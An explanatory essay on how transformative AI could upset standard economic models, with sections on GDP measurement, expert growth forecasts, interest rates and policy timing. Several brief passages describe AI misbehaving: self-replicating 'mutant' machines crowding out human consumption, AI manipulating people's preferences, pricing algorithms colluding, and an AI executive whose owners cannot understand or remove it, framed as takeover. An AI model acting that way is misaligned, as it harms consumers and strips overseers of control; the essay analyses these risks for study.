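*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a chapter for the NBER volume on transformative AI, describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which human consumption falls to zero. Machines in the model can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell them apart, so they spread until machines make only machines. Prices would normally steer resources toward what people want, but buyers can't pay less for a bad machine if they don't recognize it. Better inspection might prevent this outcome, so the model is more of a warning than a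 prediction.

### What people want stays the same

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living alongside far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has real preferences, but the parents can change many of them, often just by pointing out consequences or offering her something new.

If AI can change what people want, this weakens the argument that demand for human company will keep wages up, which assumes that the wish for a human waiter or therapist is fixed. A company selling AI companions would have a strong incentive to weaken that wish, and its AI might be very good at doing so. Human therapists could use AI to strengthen it, so the direction isn't obvious. Policies are also usually judged by whether people get what they want, but that wouldn't show that they are better off if AI had shaped those wants. Kulveit suggests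 that the law may have to protect adults' minds from some kinds of influence, much as it now protects children's.

AI can misjudge what people want even when it doesn't manipulate anyone. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop on people's behalf. If many agents make unrelated mistakes, these cancel out and prices stay about right. But if millions of people use the same agent and it is biased toward one marketplace, prices no longer reflect what buyers want. In a model by Dai and Koh, however, agents' mistakes can push prices down far enough to leave consumers better off.

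Liang's model of matchmaking is less encouraging. AI "clones" of people search for partners among an unlimited number of other clones, but the clones represent people slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on enough characteristics, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on their clones.

### Owners keep what they own

Most models assume that property is secure. Kulveit notes that ownership is often just a row in a database, and that it matters only because a state can and will enforce it. States now need people to work, pay taxes and fight. According to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, AI that replaces labor would reduce society's incentive to care about people and further entrench those who already hold power. Economics courses teach that trade is better than isolation, but Byrnes points out that someone strong enough may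 do better than either by taking other people's things.

People could also lose most of their wealth lawfully. Hadfield and Koh discuss how to hold AI agents to their contracts. One option is to make a registered person liable for everything an agent does, but the law rarely holds people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Another is to let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation, which would require the agent to own assets that a court could seize. If the law lets AI systems own capital, Zvi expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to those instructed to seek them.

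In a discussion of the essay, Kulveit gave an example in which no AI disobeys anyone. A philanthropist sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science. The foundation keeps its intellectual property, reinvests its income and never pays any of it to a person.

Even Restrepo's argument that workers as a group can't lose from AGI depends on property rights. It relies on some workers being able to move to an island and carry on as before, which protects wages only if nobody takes the island from them.

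### Markets stay competitive

In an earlier example, a lawyer charged $200 to review a contract that AI could review for $20. If many companies offer the AI, competition pushes the price toward $20 and the customer saves about $180. If one company controls it, that company can charge $199. The lawyer loses the work either way, but cheaper services make up for some of the lost pay only if there is competition. So the claim that falling wages could still buy as much as before depends on competition as well as technology.

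There is already some reason to doubt that pricing algorithms will compete. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is similar evidence from German gas stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms try too few alternatives. Forcing them to experiment more brings prices back down.

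AI could also remove what now limits the size of companies. The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every company a reason to keep growing. But very large companies are hard to run because people share knowledge slowly and need supervision. AI agents can share information almost instantly and may not need supervision to prevent slacking. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, easier coordination can cause a sudden shift from many specialized firms to a few giants active in many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power and that AI shoppers that compare every offer could increase competition.

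If 50 airlines set their fares with copies of one AI, it may even become hard to say whether there are 50 competitors or one. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so their errors don't cancel out across the economy. Automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

### AI is just another kind of capital

Economists divide most inputs into labor, which people do and nobody can own, and capital, which people build, own and trade. Byrnes argues that these categories mislead the people who know them best when they think about AGI. Byrnes uses the term to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms and robots that can start and run companies, do research and learn new skills by itself. Economists tend to class AGI as capital, like injection-molding machines, because it isn't human. They then expect it to make workers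 more productive, as machines usually have, and don't ask what goals it might have.

Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI can't settle at a stable price. A larger supply of labor needn't lower wages, because there are always new companies to start. Manufactured products get cheaper to make as factories make more of them. AGI has both properties, so making more of it is always profitable.

This describes a feedback loop well, but it doesn't refute standard economics. Supply can equal demand every day while both grow, and a shortage of chips or electricity could push costs back up. Standard growth models already include the loop. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* notes that the rapid accumulation of AI labor drives explosive growth in a range of them. The criticism therefore undermines economists' intuitions more than it undermines those models.

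Most models of wages after AGI let pay fall until everyone has a job, and this assumption matters for employment. Kulveit points out that comparative advantage is consistent with a wage of one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which in the United States would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour. At that level, explaining a task to someone would cost more than their work was worth, so nobody would hire them even for free. Such a model would predict very low pay when the actual result would be mass unemployment.

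AI could also act more like a company than like a worker or a machine. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes hypothetical AI agents that do research for different organizations and pay one another for resources. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, notes that "all tasks" includes managing. A company that automates everything except its chief executive has to wait for that person's decisions, and a rival with an AI executive might drive it out of business.

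Growiec concludes that automating all tasks implies an AI takeover. That conclusion is too strong, since shareholders could keep the power to dismiss an AI executive. But this power would be of little use if they couldn't understand what the executive was doing.

### Hardware and software instead of capital and labor

Some economists have changed the categories themselves. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, start from the observation that all production needs physical action and instructions. They call these hardware and software, and either people or machines can supply both:

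Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

L is people's physical labor and K is machines, including computers. H is human thinking and Ψ is digital software, including AI. The plus signs mean that people and machines can replace each other within hardware and within software. σ between hardware and software is below 1, so production needs both. For example, an ordinary tractor supplies hardware and its driver supplies the software, while a self-driving tractor supplies both. Both tractors are usually called capital, which hides the most important difference between them.

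A small example shows what the new categories add. Suppose machines do all the physical work, σ is 0.5, and output is 1/(1/hardware + 1/software):

| | Machines | Human thinking | AI software | Output | Pay per unit of thinking | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Ten times the machines | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 91 | 0.83 | 91% |
| AI added | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 500 | 0.25 | 5% |

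More machines make instructions scarce, so the pay for thinking more than triples. AI then wipes out the whole increase, even though it raises output more than fivefold. This is why Growiec and colleagues think it is false comfort that the Industrial Revolution created new jobs to replace those it destroyed. When machines took over physical labor, people could move into work that required more thinking, but we can't infer from that what happens when machines take over the thinking too.

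Growiec and colleagues also apply their framework to US data from 1968 to 2019. GDP grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year, of which human thinking contributed 1.1 percentage points, digital software 0.75 and physical capital 0.6. These figures are rough, because no official statistics separate the thinking in a job from the physical effort, or the software in a machine from its hardware. Growiec and colleagues assume that the more manual a job is, the less software its equipment contains. In their main calculation, software's share of capital rises by 5 percentage points over the period, but it rises by 34 points when they let the content of each job change over time.

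Growiec's *The Hardware-Software Framework* (2025) predicts that in an economy with transformative AI, growth will speed up, probably about tenfold, and the labor share will fall toward zero. People would find jobs only where they were cheaper than AI. The predictions about jobs and the labor share assume that humanity survives, another thing most models hold fixed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same framework to study growth together with existential risk.

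### Which conclusions fail?

One reader of Kulveit's essay was disappointed that it gave no clear example of a model whose conclusions fail. AI consumers and changeable preferences don't seem to undermine the predictions of explosive growth or a falling labor share. This objection is the best reply to the whole line of criticism. The hardware-software framework of Growiec and colleagues supports it, because it drops the division between capital and labor that Byrnes objects to and still reaches the same long-run result for the labor share as Restrepo.

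Conclusions about who benefits are much more fragile. Trammell and Patel predict that nearly everything will eventually belong to the heirs of the people who are richest when full automation arrives, particularly those who save the most. Zvi agrees that this follows, but only with several assumptions that their essay leaves implicit. For example, people have to remain the main owners of capital, and the law has to protect their property indefinitely, however much they own. Kulveit puts the chance that the essay's central assumptions hold at roughly 1 in 100, and the chance for those behind Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity at 1 in 1,000, but doesn't derive either figure.

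The same reader thought a short disclaimer that the analysis assumes well-behaved AI and the survival of law and markets would be enough. That seems right for a paper about the labor share, but if the paper is about who will own the world's wealth, those assumptions would determine most of the answer. Trammell and Patel do say that they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model in an economy where capital drives growth.

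The criticism also applies to predictions of explosive growth. In AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, an economist warns that a model's simplifications may stop being harmless when people use the model far outside the conditions it was built to explain.

### What GDP misses

A model can predict output correctly and still give a poor idea of how people live, because GDP counts mainly what people pay for. Suppose 100 people each pay an adviser $300 to do their taxes. Then AI does the same job for $5, and twice as many people use it. Spending falls from $30,000 to $1,000, but that much tax help would have cost $60,000 at the old price. Real GDP from tax help doubles if statisticians treat the AI as a cheaper version of the same service, but falls almost to zero if they treat it as a new product. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz discuss such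 measurement problems in their chapter of the NBER volume.

Free services are harder still to count. *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market might look like* quotes the example of a free pill that lets people live forever, which would add nothing to GDP. At first the pill would probably lower GDP, because people would spend less on hospitals. Work can also move from the market into the home. Someone who writes a will with a free AI instead of paying a lawyer may end up with one just as good, but GDP is lower, as it is when people cook instead of eating out.

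GDP could also rise without making anyone better off. Byrnes draws an analogy with slavery. Where it was legal, food for enslaved farm workers presumably counted as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If a landowner replaced slavery with a system that differed only on paper, the same food would count as consumption and GDP would go up. The electricity that AI systems use could also be counted either way. In an economy where AI did most of the work and owned much of the capital, that choice could change GDP enormously.

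Byrnes concludes that the world could change beyond recognition without especially high GDP growth, for instance if new technology was cheap while regulation kept other things expensive. This is plausible if AI mostly provides free advice and entertainment, but less so if it builds houses, power plants and robots, which people pay for and which therefore count toward GDP.

Several other measures could supplement GDP. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have measured how much people would have to be paid to give up a free service, such as Facebook, for a month. Statisticians can estimate what unpaid work at home would cost if people hired somebody to do it, and Coyle has proposed tracking how people spend their time. For an economy with AGI, the simplest improvement would be to report human consumption separately from total output.

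### A test for any paper

A reader can check a paper's hidden assumptions in three steps:

1. List what the model holds fixed. Kulveit's questions are a good start: are AI systems agents, how does the model treat their consumption, do they own capital, and what kind of government does the economy need? Today's limits on AI and the supply of land and energy belong on the list too.
2. Ask whether the AI in the model could change each item. AI that does half of all office work by 2030 probably won't overturn property law. AI that can do the work of every soldier, judge and lawmaker might.
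3. Change one item at a time and run the argument again. If the conclusion no longer follows, the item is one of its conditions and should appear wherever the conclusion does.

Here is the test for two of Trammell and Patel's conclusions:

| Suppose that | Labor share falls toward zero | Heirs of today's rich own nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can own capital | Still follows | Fails if AI systems earn the best returns |
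| States stop protecting people's property | Still follows | Fails |
| A few companies control AI | Still follows, perhaps sooner | Follows only for the owners of those companies |
| AI makes people want far more human services | Could fail | Weaker, because wages would still matter |

Trammell and Patel discuss a steep worldwide tax on capital as a remedy. It needs the same check, because it works only if governments can still make capital owners pay.

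## Put odds on capability levels and arrival dates

The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues have no probabilities attached, so they don't amount to a forecast of GDP in 2030. To turn scenarios into a forecast, multiply each scenario's outcome by its probability and add the results:

Forecast = probability₁ × outcome₁ + probability₂ × outcome₂ + …

The scenarios must not overlap, and together they have to cover everything that could happen, so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

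### Two ways to disagree

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ana and Ben agree on how fast the economy would be growing in 2040 for each date AGI might arrive. They disagree only about when it will arrive.

| When AGI arrives | Growth in 2040 | Ana's odds | Ben's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 8% | 20% | 10% |
| Later or never | 2% | 30% | 85% |
| **Forecast** | | **12.2%** | **3.5%** |

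Ana's forecast is about three and a half times Ben's, even though they could be using the same economic model. In a second illustrative example, Chloe and Dev have the same timeline but disagree about what AGI would do:

| When AGI arrives | Odds | Growth in 2040 (Chloe) | Growth in 2040 (Dev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Later or never | 50% | 2% | 2% |
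| **Forecast** | | **8.6%** | **2.8%** |

Impressive new AI systems would bring Ana's and Ben's forecasts closer together, because Ben would have to raise his odds that AGI arrives early. The same news would widen the gap between Chloe's and Dev's forecasts, from about 6 points to 16 if both became certain that AGI would arrive by 2035.

Ben and Dev forecast similar growth, 3.5 and 2.8 percent, but if AGI arrived in 2030, Ben would expect 20 percent and Dev only 4. Because overall forecasts can hide this kind of disagreement, a forecaster should publish the odds of each scenario separately from the growth expected in it.

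The weighted sum is an average, which can be far from the most likely outcome. Suppose there is an 86 percent chance that the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year for 20 years and a 14 percent chance that it grows by 15 percent. The most likely result is an economy 1.6 times its present size, but the average is 3.7 times. (Averaging the two growth rates first and then compounding gives only 2.3 times, so for long periods it is better to average the sizes.)

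### What the experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts separately for the odds and the conditional results. The team came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and universities including Yale, Stanford and Penn. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

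Respondents read descriptions of three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can review research literature as well as a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some modern homes, but not as fast as most people.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
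- Rapid: AI can compete with "the best human minds and workers" and surpass them. It can finish years of research in days, weeks or months. No freelance programmer, call center agent or bookkeeper can outperform it, and it can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people.

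The descriptions cover only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation or slow adoption could delay its use. A capability counts only if AI has it reliably and the compute costs no more than a professional's salary for the same time. These conditions cover quality and cost from the checklist in the second section, but not the number of AI workers or the cost of building the robots.

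These are the median answers. Growth is the yearly average over five years. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Growth 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
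| Growth 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Participation in 2050, overall forecast | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% |
| Participation in 2050, if rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% |

Economists' answers fit together well. On average they gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. For 2025 to 2029, their median growth forecasts in the three scenarios were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent, so the weighted sum is

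0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which is also their overall forecast.

Most of the expected fall in labor force participation would happen even without rapid AI progress, because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI.

The sample is small and may not be typical. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. To correct for who took part, they gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. The weighting affects some results more than the paper suggests. Without it, economists' forecast for participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario is 58 percent instead of 55, and their growth forecast is 4 percent instead of 3.5.

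Medians also hide the most extreme views. A quarter of the AI specialists expect growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040 (*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026).

### Is 3.5 percent growth too low?

Cunningham thinks the growth forecasts for the rapid scenario make no sense. In that scenario, AI is close to AGI by 2030 and then has another 20 years to improve. Yet economists expect growth in the late 2040s to be only 1.5 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario.

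The wording about "most" tasks, given in the second section as a partial explanation, comes from the paper's summary. The full description includes AI studio executives and robot plumbers, which makes it stronger and harder to reconcile with 3.5 percent growth.

Bottlenecks are the most natural defense of the economists' estimates. If growth moved smoothly between the survey's two periods, GDP in 2050 would be about 40 percent higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. The weak-link formula gives gains of 19 to 50 percent if AI does all cognitive work for free and people still do the physical work. The 40 percent falls within that range, so the economists' estimates are reasonable for an AI that can do cognitive work but not physical work.

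They may have had that AI in mind. Karger and colleagues found that when respondents departed from the scenario descriptions, they usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. A forecaster who does this replaces the premise with a more believable one, so the forecast may be sensible but doesn't answer the question.

Because the quantity of AI is unspecified, it could also be small enough to justify low growth for a while. A few thousand brilliant robots wouldn't change GDP much. This argument works for 2030 but is weak for the late 2040s, because companies would have had 15 years or more to build more AI, and every reason to do so if it costs less than the workers it replaces.

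The same is true of slow adoption, the reason economists cited most often, with electricity and computers as precedents. But in the rapid scenario they also expect generative AI to help with 62 percent of all working hours by 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. With adoption that widespread, growth would be low only if AI added little in each of those hours.

A better defense is that the survey asked about growth in only two periods. If the economy boomed from 2032 to 2042 and then grew more slowly from a much higher level, growth in the late 2040s could be 3.5 percent even though AI had transformed the economy. At least one respondent gave this reason, and another expected most of AI's effect to have already happened by then. A question about the level of GDP in 2050 would have separated these respondents from those who expect no boom.

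Some people defend the moderate forecasts by arguing that AGI might also lower GDP, through war or a loss of control. Cunningham replies that a forecaster who believed this would give a much wider range, with a worse bad case. But economists' bad case for the late 2040s, the growth rate they see a 10 percent chance of falling below, is slightly better in the rapid scenario (1.0 percent) than in their overall forecast (0.4 percent). A few individuals did give a much worse bad case. One superforecaster put it at minus 100 percent, citing a 40 percent chance that humanity goes extinct if AGI is developed. One economist also entered minus 100 percent, with 20 percent growth as the best case, and remarked that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

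Karger and colleagues offer another explanation: respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth rates displayed prominently next to each question.

Cunningham seems right about the scenario as written, at least for the whole period up to 2050. The forecasts look much more reasonable as answers about AI that is excellent at desk work but mediocre at manual work. If the forecasters had that kind of AI in mind, their answers don't show what economists think AGI would do.

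### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

In an earlier essay, Cunningham argued that experts disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
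| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

By this measure, economists resemble Chloe and Dev far more than Ana and Ben. But disagreement about AI can have a large effect on this measure only if the scenarios have very different outcomes. The middle half of economists put the chance of the rapid scenario between 6.7 and 20 percent. Under their median growth forecasts, shifting 13 percentage points of probability from the moderate to the rapid scenario raises expected growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. If growth in the rapid scenario were 30 percent instead, the same shift would raise expected growth by more than 3.5 points.

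So the tiny last number in the table mostly reflects the economists' earlier answer that rapid progress wouldn't change growth much. Karger and colleagues invented an example with a very different result, in which two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 percent in the rapid scenario and 2 to 2.4 percent otherwise, and the difference between scenarios accounts for 89 percent of the variance. The calculation for the real survey also caps growth at 10 percent a year, which removes much of the effect of anyone who expects explosive growth.

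Karger and colleagues acknowledge another problem. Two economists who read the same description but imagined different robots would count as disagreeing about economics, even though they disagree about AI.

Most of the variance in the table comes from economists' uncertainty about their own answers. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist gives a range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in the late 2040s. Forecasts of labor force participation also vary widely. The median forecast for 2050 is 46.6 percent among economists who expect growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 in the rapid scenario, and 58 percent among the others.

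### When might it arrive?

Published dates for highly capable AI range over more than 20 years, partly because they refer to different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published the results that June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel forecast when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The dates would be later without that assumption. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that it won't happen this century, and whose median is 2050 if it does, sees only a 40 percent chance that it will happen by 2050.

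Karger and colleagues cite an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which found a median forecast of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, including physical work. The superforecasters' date is the same only by coincidence, because their milestone doesn't include physical work.

OpenAI has a much earlier target for a narrower goal. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 statement, it said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system might be unable to do a lawyer's job, let alone a plumber's, but it could start the software feedback loop described earlier. Its arrival date may therefore matter more for growth than its narrow range of skills suggests.

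METR's evidence is about the speed of progress rather than arrival dates. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. If progress on everything else also doubled and stayed that fast, a milestone that had been ten years away would now be five years away. That is a large assumption, because most jobs consist largely of tasks that nobody has specified well.

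All of these sources have interests that could bias them. OpenAI and Anthropic have the commercial interest mentioned earlier, but they also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. METR is independent, but it needs access from the companies it assesses, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecasting panels have less at stake, but they also have less inside information. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on risks from AI, paid for the study by Karger and colleagues. Two of the colleagues, Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, have published research on explosive growth or its effect on interest rates. The study's results are moderate, so these connections seem unlikely to have inflated them.

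Odds on AI progress can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, a different panel considered the same three scenarios. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the earlier panel, and its AI specialists gave it 23 percent, compared with 15. Because the panels had different members, the higher odds may not mean that experts changed their minds. Both surveys predate most of 2026's progress, including the jump on ARC-AGI-3. The earlier-mentioned survey of US adults is more recent, but it measures what the public expects.

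An analyst who has to choose a timeline would do better to assign a probability to each of several periods, as Ana and Ben did, than to treat one of these dates as known. It is also worth checking how much the forecast changes with someone else's numbers. With the economists' odds and outcomes, expected growth in the late 2040s is about 2.6 percent a year. Changing only their growth figure for the rapid scenario, from 3.5 to 30 percent, raises expected growth to 6.3 percent, even though that scenario still has only a 14 percent chance.

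### What interest rates can tell us

People who lend money for 30 years need a view of the next 30 years, and they lose money if it is wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore examine real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) for evidence of when transformative AI might arrive.

Their argument has two branches, and both lead to higher rates:

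1. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save. An extra $1,000 means less to a future millionaire than to the same person today, so people want to borrow and spend now. Lenders can then charge more.
2. If people expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. Again, borrowers have to offer more.

In the essay that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

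A standard formula makes the first branch precise:

Real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth of consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent a year, γ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 20 percent after ten years, the real rate on a 30-year loan would be nearly 15 percent. No large economy has long-term real rates close to that, so investors clearly aren't certain of a growth explosion.

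But the test is much weaker against people who think an explosion is merely possible. Take a bond that pays $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. With the numbers above, it is worth $412 today if growth stays normal and $16 if growth explodes, because the owner would then be too rich to care much about $1,000. With a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the bond is worth

0.9 × $412 + 0.1 × $16 ≈ $372

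At that price it yields 3.3 percent a year, hardly more than the original 3 percent.

| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

For chances up to 50 percent, the figures for a catastrophe are almost the same, since a bond is worthless to someone who is dead. So we couldn't tell from a high rate which of the two outcomes investors expected. A low rate is good evidence against the view that AGI will almost certainly transform the economy soon, but weak evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will.

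Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also challenges the mechanism, arguing that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods can make it more valuable. If people expect to be able to buy an extra decade of healthy life in 2050, they have a good reason to save for it, even if they expect to be rich by then.

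Growth that goes mainly to the owners of capital raises a similar problem. An accountant who expects AI to take over accounting should save more, which pushes interest rates down. This effect is probably limited, because most savings belong to wealthy people, who would get richer. But the formula should still use how much richer lenders expect to become, rather than the average growth rate.

The second branch depends on how people behave when they fear a catastrophe. In theory, someone who sees a 30 percent chance of dying in one should save somewhat less. But many people might reasonably plan only for the 70 percent chance that they survive and need a pension. Investors who expect the world to end also have little incentive to correct the price, because it is hard to profit from that prediction.

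Long-term real rates have risen since the essay appeared in January 2023, when 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5 percent. By late 2025 they yielded roughly 2.5 percent. If AI were the only cause, the bond calculation above would imply that investors' estimate of the chance of an explosion or a catastrophe rose by about 25 percentage points. But it almost certainly wasn't, because central banks were fighting inflation for part of that time, the US government borrowed heavily, and technology companies needed enormous sums for data centers. The data centers are partly a bet on AI, but companies would also build them if they expected AI to be merely very profitable.

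## Choose policies when the arrival date is unknown

A government that has only odds on when highly capable AI will arrive still has to decide what to do this year. It could plan for the most likely date, but if that is 2045, the plan fails in every case where AI arrives in 2030. It is better to ask four questions about each policy:

1. How long does it take to build?
2. How much does it cost if AI stalls?
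3. How much harm does its absence do if AI arrives?
4. How easily can the government reverse it?

A policy that takes three years to set up will come too late if people need it in two. Policymakers therefore need to estimate the chance that AI arrives before the policy could be ready, and the median arrival date is a poor guide to that chance. They hardly need a forecast for a policy that takes a week to set up.

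### Act now or wait a year

The numbers in this example are invented. A payment system for displaced workers takes three years to build and costs $10 billion, under a contract that the government can't cancel. If mass job losses begin before the system is ready, each year without it causes $100 billion of harm. The government can start now, or wait a year for new evidence that might show the system isn't needed.

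Waiting delays completion from the end of year three to the end of year four. People go without help for one extra year if job losses begin in the first three years, and for half a year on average if they begin in the fourth.

| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that job losses begin in years 1 to 3 | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that they begin in year 4 | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of learning that the system isn't needed | 10% | 40% |
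| Expected harm from waiting | $35 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected saving from waiting | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Better choice | Start now | Wait |

The $35 billion is 0.30 × 100 + 0.10 × 50, and the $1 billion is 0.10 × 10.

Someone unsure which timeline is right should start now if they give the short one more than about a 3 percent chance. The threshold is so low because the harm is ten times the cost. If a year without the system did only $20 billion of harm, the threshold would be 36 percent.

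The option to cancel the project can also change the answer. If the government could cancel after a year, having spent a third of the money, waiting would save only 0.4 × $3.3 billion, or $1.3 billion, on the long timeline. Starting now would then make sense on either timeline.

Waiting a year is also worth less if the year brings little information. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues comes after 2027, so another year of GDP and unemployment figures might not help much in telling them apart.

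### What early action can get wrong

The example leaves out the best reason to wait, that an early policy may be wrong and hard to remove. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that government safety nets have failed in the past and could idle millions of workers. Occupational licensing shows that a rule can outlast the case for it. About 24 percent of American workers hold a license or certification, and research cited in Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) finds that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without a matching benefit. A 2027 rule requiring a human to approve every AI diagnosis might likewise remain in force long after it stopped helping patients.

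The argument against waiting is that institutions take years to build, and a crisis is a bad time to start. When the pandemic hit, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. These states took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. For this kind of reason, Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects waiting and recommends policies that governments can speed up or scale back as they learn more.

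The argument for waiting is stronger for some policies than others. It is strong for rules that restrict how people use AI, because a mistaken rule slows useful adoption and creates groups who want to keep it. It is weak for computer systems and statistics, which would be useful even in an ordinary recession. A rule that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it falls between these cases.

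### Sort the proposals

Applying the four questions gives a rough order for the measures. The entries are judgments, and a reader who expects highly capable AI very soon would move some measures up.

| Measure | Time to build | Cost if AI stalls | Harm of absence if AI arrives | Reversal | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI use and jobs | 1–2 years | Small | Large | Easy | Now |
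| Faster benefit systems | Several years | Small | Large | Rarely necessary | Now |
| Small capital accounts for everyone | Decades to grow | Modest | Large | Hard | Now |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Months, if systems work | Almost none | Large | Easy | Prepare, with a trigger |
| Limits on the pace of automation | A year or more | Large | Disputed | Hard | Prepare, with a strict trigger |
| Large basic income | 1–2 years | Very large | Large under AGI | Hard | Later |
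| Tax on capital that AI systems own | Years | Large | Large if they own much | Hard | Later |

Many proposals published in 2026 fit this order fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommends collecting better data and piloting wage insurance and applied training, because these make sense whether AI destroys few jobs or many. In April, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* called for repairing existing programs first, then defining support that expands automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. It also proposed a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth.

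Anthropic's June 2026 framework has three tiers, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it recommends capital accounts, wage insurance and training grants. At about 10 percent, it adds longer unemployment benefits and would support rules that slow job displacement, as long as they apply to every firm. If unemployment rises above historical peaks, it lists new taxes and a universal basic income as possibilities but doesn't yet advocate any of them. Its recommendations are designed for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, which is a weakness because some of the policies take a long time to set up.

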